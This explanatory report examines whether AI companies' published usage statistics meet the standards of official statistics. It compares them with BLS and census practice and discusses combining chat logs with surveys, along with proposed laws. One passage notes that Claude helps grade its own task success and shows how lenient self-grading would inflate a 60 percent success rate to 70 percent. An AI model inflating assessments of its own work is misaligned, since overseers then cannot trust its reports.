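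Donated chats could also fix the main weakness of Anthropic's pilot without giving anyone access to the company's logs. The outside groups had to test their questions on WildChat, which doesn't resemble Claude's traffic. If a few thousand Claude users downloaded their conversations and donated them, the researchers could read them, label them by hand, and compare their labels with Claude's. This could expose a badly worded question even if the volunteers weren't representative, as long as they used Claude for a wide range of things.

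## What makes a statistic independent, and who meets the standard?

Even if users donated their chats, an AI company would decide which statistics to publish and when. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the analyses AI labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. Governments have a similar conflict of interest, since a president can gain from a strong jobs figure or a low inflation rate. Statisticians have spent decades writing rules to protect official figures from such pressure, and the same rules are a useful test of company data.

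### The rules for official statistics

The broadest rules are the ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in January 2014. The first covers relevance, impartiality and equal access, according to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) handbook *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. Under other principles, agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds alone, publish information about their sources and methods, and use records about individuals only for statistics. No court enforces these principles, so a government that ignores them mainly risks damage to its reputation.

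The European Statistics Code of Practice, last revised in 2017, gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. It also requires the law to state the grounds on which a government can remove the head, and those grounds can't compromise professional or scientific independence.

Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics is based on trustworthiness, quality and value. A regulator checks official figures against it and can withdraw their accreditation. Producers normally announce release dates at least four weeks ahead. Organizations outside government can adopt the code voluntarily, so an AI company could too.

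Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 set out the basic duties of US statistical agencies in 2014, and the Evidence Act of 2018 made them law (AERA, *OMB Issues Final Trust Regulation Rule*, 2024). One part of that act, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, protects the answers people and firms give. An employee who deliberately discloses them can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

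The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), known as the "trust regulation", sets out the detailed requirements. It covers 16 agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Under it, an agency's parent department can't require that it approve the content of the agency's statistics, and department staff can't comment publicly on a figure before its release.

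These codes overlap enough to give seven tests for any producer of statistics:

- Statisticians control the methods, without approval from ministers or executives.
- The producer fixes release dates in advance.
- Everyone gets the figures at the same time, with few exceptions.
- The producer publishes its methods and explains its revisions and mistakes.
- Information about individuals stays confidential and serves only statistical purposes.
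- The producer has a duty to publish results it would rather not publish.
- Each figure comes with a statement of its coverage and likely error.

### How the companies' figures compare

| Test | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals | What outsiders can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of methods | Named researchers on the company's staff | Named authors, including a Harvard economist | Whether executives asked for changes |
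| Fixed release dates | Irregular intervals | A promise of quarterly updates | Whether a company delayed a result |
| Equal access | Free data under an open licence | Free data under an open licence | Who saw the results early |
| Methods and revisions | Published methods, data and code | Full classifier instructions and numbered versions | Whether the method, rerun on the chats, gives the same figures |
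| Confidentiality | Automated labelling and minimum group sizes | Automated labelling, minimum group sizes and added noise | Whether the safeguards always work as described |
| Unwelcome results | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | What the company left out |
| Coverage and error | Stated limits and some confidence intervals | Stated limits, but no error margins in the first data files | How accurate the classifiers are on real chats |

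Both companies do well on access. Anthropic's licence lets anyone reuse its data with attribution, and its code has a similarly permissive licence, according to a copy of the dataset's notes (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI licenses its data in the same way. Its documentation includes the full wording of the instructions it gave its classifiers, which is more than many survey organizations publish about how they code written answers.

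The first Signals files contained only shares and rankings, though, with no message counts. A country could stay tenth in messages per person while its use doubled, or rise to ninth while its use fell. The files also leave out the figure that matters most to OpenAI's business, its number of weekly users, which comes from company announcements.

Anthropic's release dates are the easiest thing to improve. The first five editions of the Economic Index came out between 45 and 172 days apart. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from February 5 to 12 and came out about six weeks later. In mid-November, the latest update on the Anthropic dashboard was still dated June 26. There may be an ordinary reason for this, such as a small team with other work, but when a producer has no published timetable, nobody can tell a routine delay from a decision to hold back bad news.

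OpenAI's named authors make Signals more credible, but OpenAI published the launch report under "Global affairs", the name of its department for government relations. In the report, OpenAI suggested that if usage looks more like augmentation than replacement, policymakers should shift their attention towards productivity, mobility and the quality of work. That may be good advice, but OpenAI has an interest in governments worrying less about job losses, and a statistical agency under the US regulation couldn't present its figures in a way that favoured a particular policy.

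Anthropic has a different problem with control of its methods, because its product helps to grade itself. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) estimated how successful Claude was by asking Claude questions about transcripts. If Claude succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks but, when grading, counted a quarter of the failures as successes, the reported success rate would be 70 percent, even if nobody intended to inflate it.

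Confidentiality is harder to score. The technical protections are strong, and OpenAI adds noise, a method the Census Bureau also uses. But an official agency can use confidential answers only for statistics. Anthropic and OpenAI hold chats to run a service, and they also use them to find abuse and, where users allow it, to train models. An AI company's ordinary logs therefore can't meet the statistics-only rule, however careful its researchers are.

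Both companies state the main gaps in their coverage. OpenAI warns that Signals probably underrepresents business use, and Anthropic (2026) says its survey doesn't represent the general population. They are less consistent about error. OpenAI warned that some series in its first release were more variable than others, but the data files had no column for the margin of error, so a reader couldn't tell from them which figures were less reliable. For a global share of 30 percent, based on 100,000 messages, random sampling alone gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. If a small US state contributed 300 messages over the year, the margin for the same share would be about 5 points, before any added noise or classifier error.

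### Results the companies might not like

Anthropic has published some results that are unfavorable to its products. In January it halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after accounting for how often Claude fails, according to The Decoder. In October, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

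It is not clear that the hiring result goes against Anthropic's interests. It is bad news for graduates looking for work, but the same paper found that staff were producing more code and closing more sales, and an investor might take all this as evidence that Claude can do a junior engineer's job. A fall in the use of Claude or a rise in successful fraud would be a harder test of whether Anthropic publishes results that hurt it.

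*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has held back unfavorable findings without a list of the studies it began but didn't publish.

Leaving out unfavorable results can considerably distort the picture. Suppose a company tracks many measures of how AI affects work, none of them has changed, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About half of the measures will appear to have risen. If the company publishes only those, they will show an average increase of about 1.6 points. A company could largely remove the suspicion of selective reporting by announcing its measures in advance and publishing all of them on a fixed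 date.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. It is reasonable to infer, though there is no direct evidence yet, that the listing raises both the company's stake in its usage figures and the penalty for false ones. Growth in use now affects a public share price, and employees who own shares gain when it rises. But US securities law applies to what the company tells investors, and a listed company has many more shareholders who might sue over a false statement. Analysts also have a reason to look for mistakes, as do short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

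Twitter's experience offers some support for the second half of this argument. In April 2022, Twitter corrected its past figures for daily users in a quarterly report to investors. It had overstated them by up to 1.9 million because it counted people with several linked accounts more than once, a problem similar to that of duplicate accounts and cookies in OpenAI's weekly total. The error had lasted nearly three years despite the scrutiny Twitter received as a listed company.

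The law is also much more effective against false statements than against omissions. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for leaving something out unless the omission makes another statement misleading. So the listing gives Anthropic a stronger reason not to invent a usage figure, but only a limited reason to publish an unfavorable one.

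The commercial incentive also varies from one figure to another. A company gains from a high count of users and a low count of crimes involving its product. For automation, its interests conflict, since customers may pay more for AI that replaces labour, while voters and regulators may object to it. For other figures the incentive is weak. Anthropic, for example, has little to gain from exaggerating how many people ask for recipes at 6 p.m. Readers therefore have to consider the incentive behind each figure separately.

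### The firing of the US labour statistics chief

Government statisticians also deal with people who have a stake in their numbers. On August 1, 2025, the BLS reported that the US economy added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to ANI's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. The BLS named William Wiatrowski, a longtime official, acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025).

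The revisions were unusually large, averaging 129,000 jobs a month, well over twice the average for 2025. But large revisions are weak evidence of manipulation, because the BLS publishes its first estimate before many employers have replied and corrects it when they do. ADP had already reported a fall in private employment for June. William Beach, who held McEntarfer's job during Trump's first term, said that commissioners don't see the figures until staff have finalized them.

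US rules protect the agency's methods better than they protect its head. The trust regulation keeps departments from interfering with releases, but the law that sets the commissioner's four-year term also allows earlier removal. The European code tries to protect chief statisticians from being fired over unwelcome figures.

Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticized the BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had worked at the BLS since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. He promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the agency would announce it in advance.

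There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since McEntarfer was fired. The BLS has continued to report months with job losses. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to her firing. This shows why fixed release dates matter, since an organization that could choose when to publish might well have waited until after the vote.

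The threat to independence remains, however. The Trump administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, mostly people who work on policy. Erica Groshen, another former commissioner, told Mutikani she feared that the administration would include statisticians. Statisticians don't make policy, although their figures affect it. A president might need to fire only a few of them to make the rest more cautious about publishing bad news, and that caution would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

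Politics has already affected the official measurement of AI, because a presidential order led the Census Bureau to adopt the term "Super Intelligence" in its business survey. Survey designers would rarely choose to rename what they are measuring partway through a series, and the professional-control test is meant to prevent such changes from being imposed on them.

Statistical agencies also need money and staff, and a government could weaken an agency by cutting them, without changing any figures. Mutikani cites an estimate that more than a third of senior positions at the BLS were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 the agency collected fewer prices for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. Heckman (2026) reports in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that the Census Bureau has also lost many staff, and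 that experts say it will take time to replace their knowledge.

### What the shutdown left out

A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 stopped most official data collection. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first missing month in the series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* that it didn't try to collect the missing survey answers afterwards.

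The BLS was open about the damage to the next month's figures. The survey's response rate fell to 64.0 percent in November, the lowest on record. Changes in the unemployment rate normally have to reach about 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant, but for November the threshold was 0.26. The agency published the three causes and their sizes:

1.04 (fewer responses) × 1.06 (changed weighting) × 1.12 (comparison over two months) ≈ 1.23

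Anyone using the figure could see that it was about 23 percent less precise than usual, and why. Neither AI company has published anything comparable for its usage series.

The missing prices were a harder problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* describes how the agency assumed that October prices were the same as the last ones it had collected. For most goods and services, the resulting error lasted only a month, because the November figure included two months of price changes.

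Rents took much longer to correct. The BLS divides its sample of homes into six groups and checks one group each month, so it checks each home twice a year. To estimate the monthly change, it takes the sixth root of the change over six months. The agency assumed that rents for the homes due to be checked in October hadn't changed since their last check in April.

Suppose all rents were rising by 0.3 percent a month. The index would show no increase in October, then the correct 0.3 percent in each of the next five months. In April 2026, when the agency returned to the October group, it would find 12 months of increases and treat them as six:

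(1.003¹²)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 0.6 percent

That extra 0.3 percent would bring the index back to the right level, but until then it would be too low. Rents, including an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, make up about a third of the index, so in this example overall annual inflation would look about 0.1 percentage points too low for half a year.

The BLS knew that its method could understate inflation when prices were rising. It kept the method partly because it had no time to test new software or hold a public consultation, and partly because a last-minute judgement might have looked like manipulation. That worry was sensible because the president had accused the agency of rigging its figures only a few months earlier. But the rules protecting independence made the figure somewhat less accurate than a good improvised estimate might have been.

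The Bureau of Labor Statistics had more time to deal with missing data on household spending, which it needs for the weights in its 2027 price indexes. It discussed the options with outside experts at open meetings in May 2026 and announced its choice in June, before publishing any of the affected figures. An AI company could follow the same procedure when it changes a classifier.

### How online prices exposed Argentina's inflation figures

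Argentina's government took control of its inflation statistics in early 2007, when it replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. Reported inflation soon fell well below what shoppers, private economists and some provincial statistics offices were finding. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because its payments on some bonds rose with official inflation.

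As a graduate student at Harvard, Alberto Cavallo began using software to collect prices daily from large supermarkets' websites. He later founded the Billion Prices Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the economist Roberto Rigobon. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his price index for Argentina rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official index rose by about 8 percent. At those rates, prices would have risen by a total of about 89 percent over the three and a half years, compared with 31 percent at the official rate.

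Supermarket websites don't represent everything people buy. They leave out rent, haircuts and street markets, and the shops in the sample weren't chosen at random. To test whether this made the online indexes unreliable, Cavallo used the same method in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where those indexes stayed fairly close to the official ones. If online prices were simply a bad guide to inflation, the two should have diverged in those countries too.

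The government fined economists who published higher private estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, the first such censure of any country. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the discredited index and introduced another in June 2016.

Cavallo could collect Argentine supermarket prices because shops post them for customers to see, and neither INDEC nor the shops could easily prevent him. Chat logs aren't public, so if OpenAI misreported what people ask ChatGPT, no academic could gather the true figures from a public website. The Argentine case, often cited as a reason to trust private data over official data, therefore gives less support for trusting company chat logs.

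### What independence can't fix

Leaving aside chance, the error in a published figure has three main parts:

error = selection error + measurement error + deliberate distortion

Independence mainly protects against deliberate distortion. In Argentina, distortion was by far the largest part of the error in the official price index, so an independent index based on an unrepresentative set of shops was much more accurate than the official one, which had a proper sample. But the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey was independent and still overestimated vaccination in 2021.

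Current figures on AI adoption look more like the vaccination case. Nobody has shown that Anthropic, OpenAI or the Census Bureau has falsified any of them. The large known discrepancies come from unrepresentative users, low response rates and the wording of questions, and an independent producer could have the same problems. Better samples and questions would probably make these figures more accurate than putting someone else in charge of them would.

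A company that counts cases of misuse also looks worse when the count is high. Surveys, web traffic or revenue would probably reveal an understated number of users eventually, but they might not reveal an understated number of frauds, so independent control would matter most for misuse statistics.

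## How could company data and official statistics be combined?

AI companies have detailed records of unrepresentative users, while statistical agencies have less detailed answers from much more representative samples. One way to combine them is benchmarking, which uses a slower, more trustworthy series to correct a fast but biased one.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants to know how much AI users delegate, meaning the share of the tasks they bring to a chatbot that they hand over completely. Group A, mostly programmers and analysts, is 10 percent of workers, and a survey finds that 80 percent of them use AI. Group B is the other 90 percent, and 30 percent of them use it. One company's logs show that its users in group A delegate 70 percent of their tasks and its users in group B delegate 30 percent. But group A makes up 60 percent of the company's users, so the average user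 in the logs delegates more than half:

raw average = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent

The survey shows that this mix is wrong. Out of every 100 workers, 8 are AI users in group A and 27 are AI users in group B, so group A should make up only 8 out of 35 users, or about 23 percent:

weighted average = (8 × 70 + 27 × 30) / 35 ≈ 39 percent

This counts each of the company's users in group A as about 0.38 of a user and each in group B as about 1.93. Matching the logs to the whole workforce, roughly as Yin and Ogut did, would instead give 34 percent, because it would also give weight to the 65 workers who don't use AI.

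The weighted figure doesn't depend much on the exact adoption rate. If 45 percent of group B used AI instead of 30 percent, the figure would fall only from 39 to 37 percent. This helps because adoption estimates vary so much between surveys.

Statisticians can also use company logs to estimate adoption between surveys. Suppose the January survey puts adoption at 35 percent, and the company's user count grows by 10 percent by March. A simple nowcast for March would be 38.5 percent. If the April survey then finds 36 percent, much of the company's growth probably came from people who already used a rival product. Statisticians would base their next estimate on the 36 percent figure, as ARGO kept correcting its flu estimates against the CDC's figures.

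### What weighting can't repair

The weighted average assumes that the company's users in each group resemble all AI users in that group. If the people in group B who chose this chatbot were unusually keen, and the typical AI user in group B delegated only 20 percent of tasks, the true average would be 31 percent. Dividing workers into smaller groups would help if the keen users were concentrated in certain occupations or age groups, but most surveys are too small to measure adoption in hundreds of groups.

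Rival products are another problem, because the survey counts users of any AI while the logs cover only one company's products. Suppose half of the AI users in group B use a rival's office software and delegate 50 percent of their tasks to it. The average would be 40 percent for group B and 47 percent overall, so the raw figure of 54 percent would be slightly closer to the truth than the corrected one. Surveys could reduce this problem by asking people which products they use, but the statistician would still need the rival's logs.

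Neither source shows what non-users would do if they started using AI. If adoption in group B doubled to 60 percent and the new users behaved like the group's existing users, the average share of tasks that users delegate would be 35 percent. If the new users delegated 10 percent of their tasks, the average would be 26 percent. A government planning for wider adoption therefore can't assume that the average will stay at 39 percent.

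### Brookings' index of AI intensity

A single researcher could weight one company's logs. *Counting AI*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes a national system covering all the major AI providers. These providers already count the tokens or queries that their models process. They would convert the counts into a common unit, Normalized Token Equivalents, and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, would write the rules for measuring and reporting the data.

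Brookings proposes combining this index with surveys by the Census Bureau and Gallup, and compares it to GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of economic growth. The proposal's corresponding author works partly for Gallup, but the reason for including surveys is sound because token counts can't measure how many people or firms use no AI.

The weakest part of the proposal is its unit, the token. Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and gets a summary, using 10,000 tokens. A month later, she gives a similar contract to an agent, which rereads it at each of 50 steps and uses 500,000 tokens to produce an equally good summary. Her contribution to the index would rise fiftyfold, although AI had done the same amount of useful work. If the next version of the agent needed half as many steps, her contribution would fall by half.

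One proposed use of the index is as an early warning for workers. Brookings suggests that a surge of AI use in legal services could signal a coming change in demand for lawyers. But the index would also surge if law firms moved from chatbots to agents. Employers could also raise it by setting targets for how much their staff use AI.

Normalizing the tokens doesn't solve this. Normalization is meant to make different kinds of models comparable, for example by converting an image into an equivalent amount of text, but someone would have to choose the conversion rate. If NIST based the rate on price, a price cut could look like a fall in use. If NIST based it on computing power, a more efficient model could look like one too.

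Providers could make the index much more useful by reporting usage separately for chatbots, agents and automated software, along with the number of active users and finished tasks. Analysts could then tell whether token use was rising because more people were using AI or because each task needed more tokens. Finished tasks are harder to define than tokens, but even a rough count would help.

Brookings also suggests using the index to plan electricity supply. Tokens suit this purpose better, because an agent that rereads a contract 50 times does use more computing power. However, the regional figures would show where users are, and a law firm in Ohio may be using a data centre in Texas.

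### Who knows which industry a customer belongs to?

The index also needs an industry for each customer. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, Goldschlag doubts that AI companies have the information to provide one. US industry codes apply to establishments, meaning individual business locations, while an AI company may know only which firm pays the bill. A retailer with shops, warehouses and a bank could have one contract covering all three, and the provider would have to guess how to divide the tokens between retail, transport and finance.

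Goldschlag recommends data-sharing agreements under which an AI company would give a statistical agency a list of its business customers, and the agency would find each one in its confidential records. The Census Bureau already matches the names on public patent records to its data on businesses in much the same way. The agency could then compare hiring, pay and productivity at firms that buy a lot of AI with those at firms that buy little or none.

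This would be a better use of company data than publishing more totals, because it connects AI use to results that no AI company can see. It would also be much less intrusive than sharing chats, since the agency would need only customers' names and how much they used AI. But it would miss employees who use personal accounts at work, and a firm that got AI through another company's software might not be on any AI company's customer list. The agency would count some AI users as non-users, which would probably make the differences between the two groups look smaller than they are.

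### The case for investing in surveys

Company data are a secondary part of Goldschlag's plan, since most of his 11 recommendations concern surveys and records the US government already has. He argues that private data can't show national rates of AI use unless someone reweights them properly, and that a company may stop publishing its data when doing so is no longer profitable. He has worked on Census Bureau studies of AI, so his confidence in the statistical agencies isn't surprising, but both criticisms are right.

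Several of his recommendations would improve the weights used in examples like the one above. The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of more than 65,000 households, has no questions about AI. The Real-Time Population Survey does, but each of its 2024 waves had only 2,500 to 5,000 responses. Adding AI questions to the larger survey would give much more precise adoption rates for different kinds of workers.

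Existing surveys of firms ask about AI, but each has a weakness. The Annual Business Survey covers up to 850,000 businesses, but it doesn't ask about AI every year, and its answers about 2020 to 2022 weren't published until autumn 2024. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much faster, but the Census Bureau withholds about 28 percent of its state-level figures because they might reveal confidential information. Goldschlag wants both surveys to include detailed AI questions every year.

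His most useful idea is to link firms' survey answers to employment records. The Census Bureau already turns states' unemployment-insurance records into quarterly figures on hiring, departures and earnings, with a delay of about nine months. If it linked these records to the business surveys, it could compare hiring at firms that say they use AI and firms that say they don't, which the ADP study of young workers couldn't do.

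The records mostly lack workers' occupations, which limits what they can show about particular jobs. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from income-tax returns, where people write them in, or asking states to collect them from employers, as Washington state has begun to do. Government researchers have already done much of the work on tax returns. Collecting occupations from employers would be simpler for the Census Bureau, but someone would have to persuade the states to use the same codes.

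Goldschlag is less convincing when he proposes asking employers how many people they hired or laid off because of AI. New York employers had a checkbox for this and none ticked it. A confidential survey would give employers less reason to hide the answer, but many still wouldn't know it. Goldschlag accepts that such questions will become less useful as AI becomes harder to separate from the rest of a firm's work.

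Better questions also won't fix the low response rate of the Census Bureau's fast business survey, and a longer questionnaire might discourage even more firms from responding. Linking survey answers to existing records seems better than adding many new questions, because it gives the Census Bureau more information without more work for firms.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering part of this plan. On June 10, 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, with Senators Jim Banks and Todd Young, introduced S. 4742, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or AI DATA Act. The Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the bill doesn't appear to have moved since.

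Kelly (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*, explains that some important labour surveys are vulnerable because no law explicitly authorizes them. The bill would authorize three of them. One tracks job openings, hiring and layoffs, another records how people spend their time, and the third follows the same people over many years. Every quarter for ten years, the Census Bureau would also have to include questions in its business survey about AI adoption and its effects on workers. The Departments of Labor and Commerce would have to publish an annual report combining the results with other federal data.

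The ten-year guarantee is the most valuable part because a regular series would make it much easier to see how firms' use of AI changes. The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, but it has run its detailed supplement only twice, in 2023–24 and 2025–26. Requiring the questions wouldn't necessarily keep their wording the same, though, and a change like the switch to "Super Intelligence" could still make later answers impossible to compare with earlier ones.

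Kelly's summary includes no requirement for AI companies to share their logs. Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would encourage companies to voluntarily share data on their AI adoption, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). It would also require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

At a Senate hearing in July, experts asked for changes that would help whichever bill passed. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center wanted standard definitions, so that different sources would measure the same thing. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted to link business surveys to data on hiring and wages, as Goldschlag does. Roll Call reports that she also asked for a faster measure of how many people are starting to work for themselves. That measure would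 help cover the freelancers missing from payroll records.

### Have companies kept the New Delhi commitments?

AI companies have also voluntarily promised to publish more. On February 19, 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, a group of them agreed to publish insights from anonymized, combined usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names 11 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as well as Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

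India's technology ministry said the aim was to provide evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026) explains that the companies can publish the data themselves or share them through international collaborations.

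Three of the largest signatories have published substantial usage data since the summit. OpenAI has released several versions of Signals, Anthropic has continued its Economic Index, and Google published its first ATLAS report in July. But Anthropic started its index a year before the summit and OpenAI launched Signals in the same month as the summit, so the commitment probably didn't cause either. It is more likely to have led to Google's report, though Google may have been planning the report anyway.

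Microsoft published research on Copilot before the summit. Similarly detailed reports from Meta, Amazon and the smaller signatories are much harder to find, though these companies have until the 2027 summit to publish them.

It will be hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise, because a single chart could count as an "insight". The companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where organizations describe how they develop AI safely. Reports submitted by September 1, 2026, will contribute to the OECD's next review. These reports could show which companies say they have published data, but researchers would still need the data itself.

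Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements (Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A useful next step for statistics would be for the signatories to agree on a few common measures before Geneva. Each company currently chooses its own definitions. If every company used the same definitions to report weekly users by country and the share of conversations about work, a statistician could combine the results.

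### What the 2024 change to EU statistics law allows

European statistical offices have a stronger legal position. An amendment to the EU's main law on statistics, which took effect in December 2024, gives Eurostat and national statistical offices a legal basis for requesting data from private companies when they need it to produce European statistics. Mobile-phone records, for example, can show how many people visit a region, and card payments can show how much they spend there.

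Unlike Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the statistics law is for official statisticians and doesn't depend on whether the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

The law should be most useful for fairly simple figures. Eurostat already publishes the share of European firms that use AI, so it could make a good case for needing the number of business customers by country and firm size to check its survey. It would have a much weaker case for requesting conversations, since it could hardly argue that it needs to read chats to count firms. Questions about what people use AI for fall in between. A statistical office could ask the company to run an agreed classifier and send only the totals, but it would need some way to check the results.

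### A role for governments after release

Britain has a similar power under the Digital Economy Act 2017, and Stein and colleagues suggest it as a template for AI. They want governments to go well beyond statistics and monitor AI after companies release it, by connecting information on which industries use which models, what people use them for, and what harm follows.

In recruitment, for example, usage data might show that hundreds of employers screen CVs with the same model, while complaints to a regulator might show that applicants with certain names are often rejected. The regulator would find it hard to act on either fact alone, but together they would give it a reason to test that model for bias and an idea of how many applicants might be affected.

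Stein and colleagues compare this to medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration monitors a drug's effects across the population after approving it. If it finds a problem, it can add a warning or take the drug off the market. The comparison is helpful but makes AI data sound better than it is, because a prescription records a particular drug and patient, while a person might use three chatbots in a week without identifying herself to any of them.

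Governments could request several kinds of figures from companies now, though each has drawbacks. Total use is easy to report but too coarse to explain much, and a survey may measure it well enough. Use by industry or region could show where a country relies heavily on one model, but it might also show competitors where to find customers. Companies could report how many requests they refused and how many accounts they closed for misuse, but this would give them a reason to look less hard for misuse. A government that required these figures would therefore also need outsiders to check conversations that the companies hadn't flagged.

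### Voluntary, contractual or compulsory?

The proposals rely on companies publishing whatever data they choose, sharing data under a contract with a statistical agency, or supplying data because the law requires it.

| | Voluntary publication | Contract with an agency | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company decides how much to spend | The two sides agree who pays | Every company covered has to comply, and the government has to enforce the law |
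| Privacy | Usually only totals leave the company | The agency may receive customers' names, under strict limits on their use | Depends on what the law lets the agency request |
| Trade secrets | The company leaves out anything sensitive | The contract can limit what the agency publishes | The agency may see secrets but has to protect them |
| Continuity | The company can stop at any time | Secure until the contract ends | Secure until the law changes |

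Voluntary publication is quick and flexible, and most of what outsiders know about chatbot use comes from it. But companies can easily stop sharing, as happened when the Federal Reserve lost access to ADP's payroll data. Stein and colleagues also warn of selection bias, because companies on good terms with a government may share the most. If only the three most open companies shared their data, the combined figures could miss the products that people use most for fraud.

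A contract works well when the agency and the company must each do part of the work, as in matching customers to employment records. It could specify the data format and require the company to give several months' notice before it stops supplying data and to run the old and new versions side by side when it changes a classifier. But a company can refuse to sign or renew the contract.

Requiring companies to supply data works best for a few basic figures that every large provider can produce, such as active users by country. It makes coverage much more complete and prevents companies from withdrawing when the numbers look bad. It is less suitable for detailed categories of use, because AI products change quickly and a form that takes two years to approve could be out of date by the time companies fill it in. Such requirements can also be slow to introduce. In late August, for example, supporters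 of a New York bill that would make employers report AI's effects on their workforce were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate).

### The companies' objections

Companies can object that their users expect privacy, which is a strong argument against giving a government people's chats but a much weaker one against supplying totals. Some users would presumably stop asking a chatbot about their health or immigration status if they thought officials might read the answers. Brookings proposes that companies combine and anonymize the data before sharing them, and US law already restricts the Census Bureau's use of confidential business records to statistics. Companies also already analyse usage data to find misuse, as Stein and colleagues point out, so a government wouldn't be introducing the practice.

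The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer because there are few large AI companies. Suppose two providers supply nearly all the AI used by insurers, and an agency publishes a total of 100 billion tokens. A provider that supplied 60 billion could subtract its own figure and learn that its rival supplied about 40 billion. Statistical agencies usually prevent this by withholding the figure or combining it with figures from other industries. The agency could still use the withheld figures to correct its own estimates, but the public would get less detail than the proposals suggest.

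Stein and colleagues also reply that keeping this information private protects the companies that already dominate the market. Publishing it could help new competitors find poorly served industries. That may be good for the economy, but the argument is unlikely to persuade the companies that would lose customers.

Cost is a weaker objection for basic figures, since providers already count tokens to bill customers. Sorting customers by industry would cost more, which is a good reason to let agencies do it. Even simple reports would burden a small developer more than OpenAI, so a law could apply only to companies with more than a certain number of users. Exempting smaller companies would leave a small gap in data on adoption but might leave a larger one in data on misuse, because criminals can choose obscure products.

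Companies can also argue that detailed misuse figures would help attackers find methods that work. An agency could publish broad totals and share the details only with investigators. However, Stein and colleagues note that complete confidentiality has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. If only a company and its regulator know how often a safeguard fails, the public can't tell whether either is doing enough about it.
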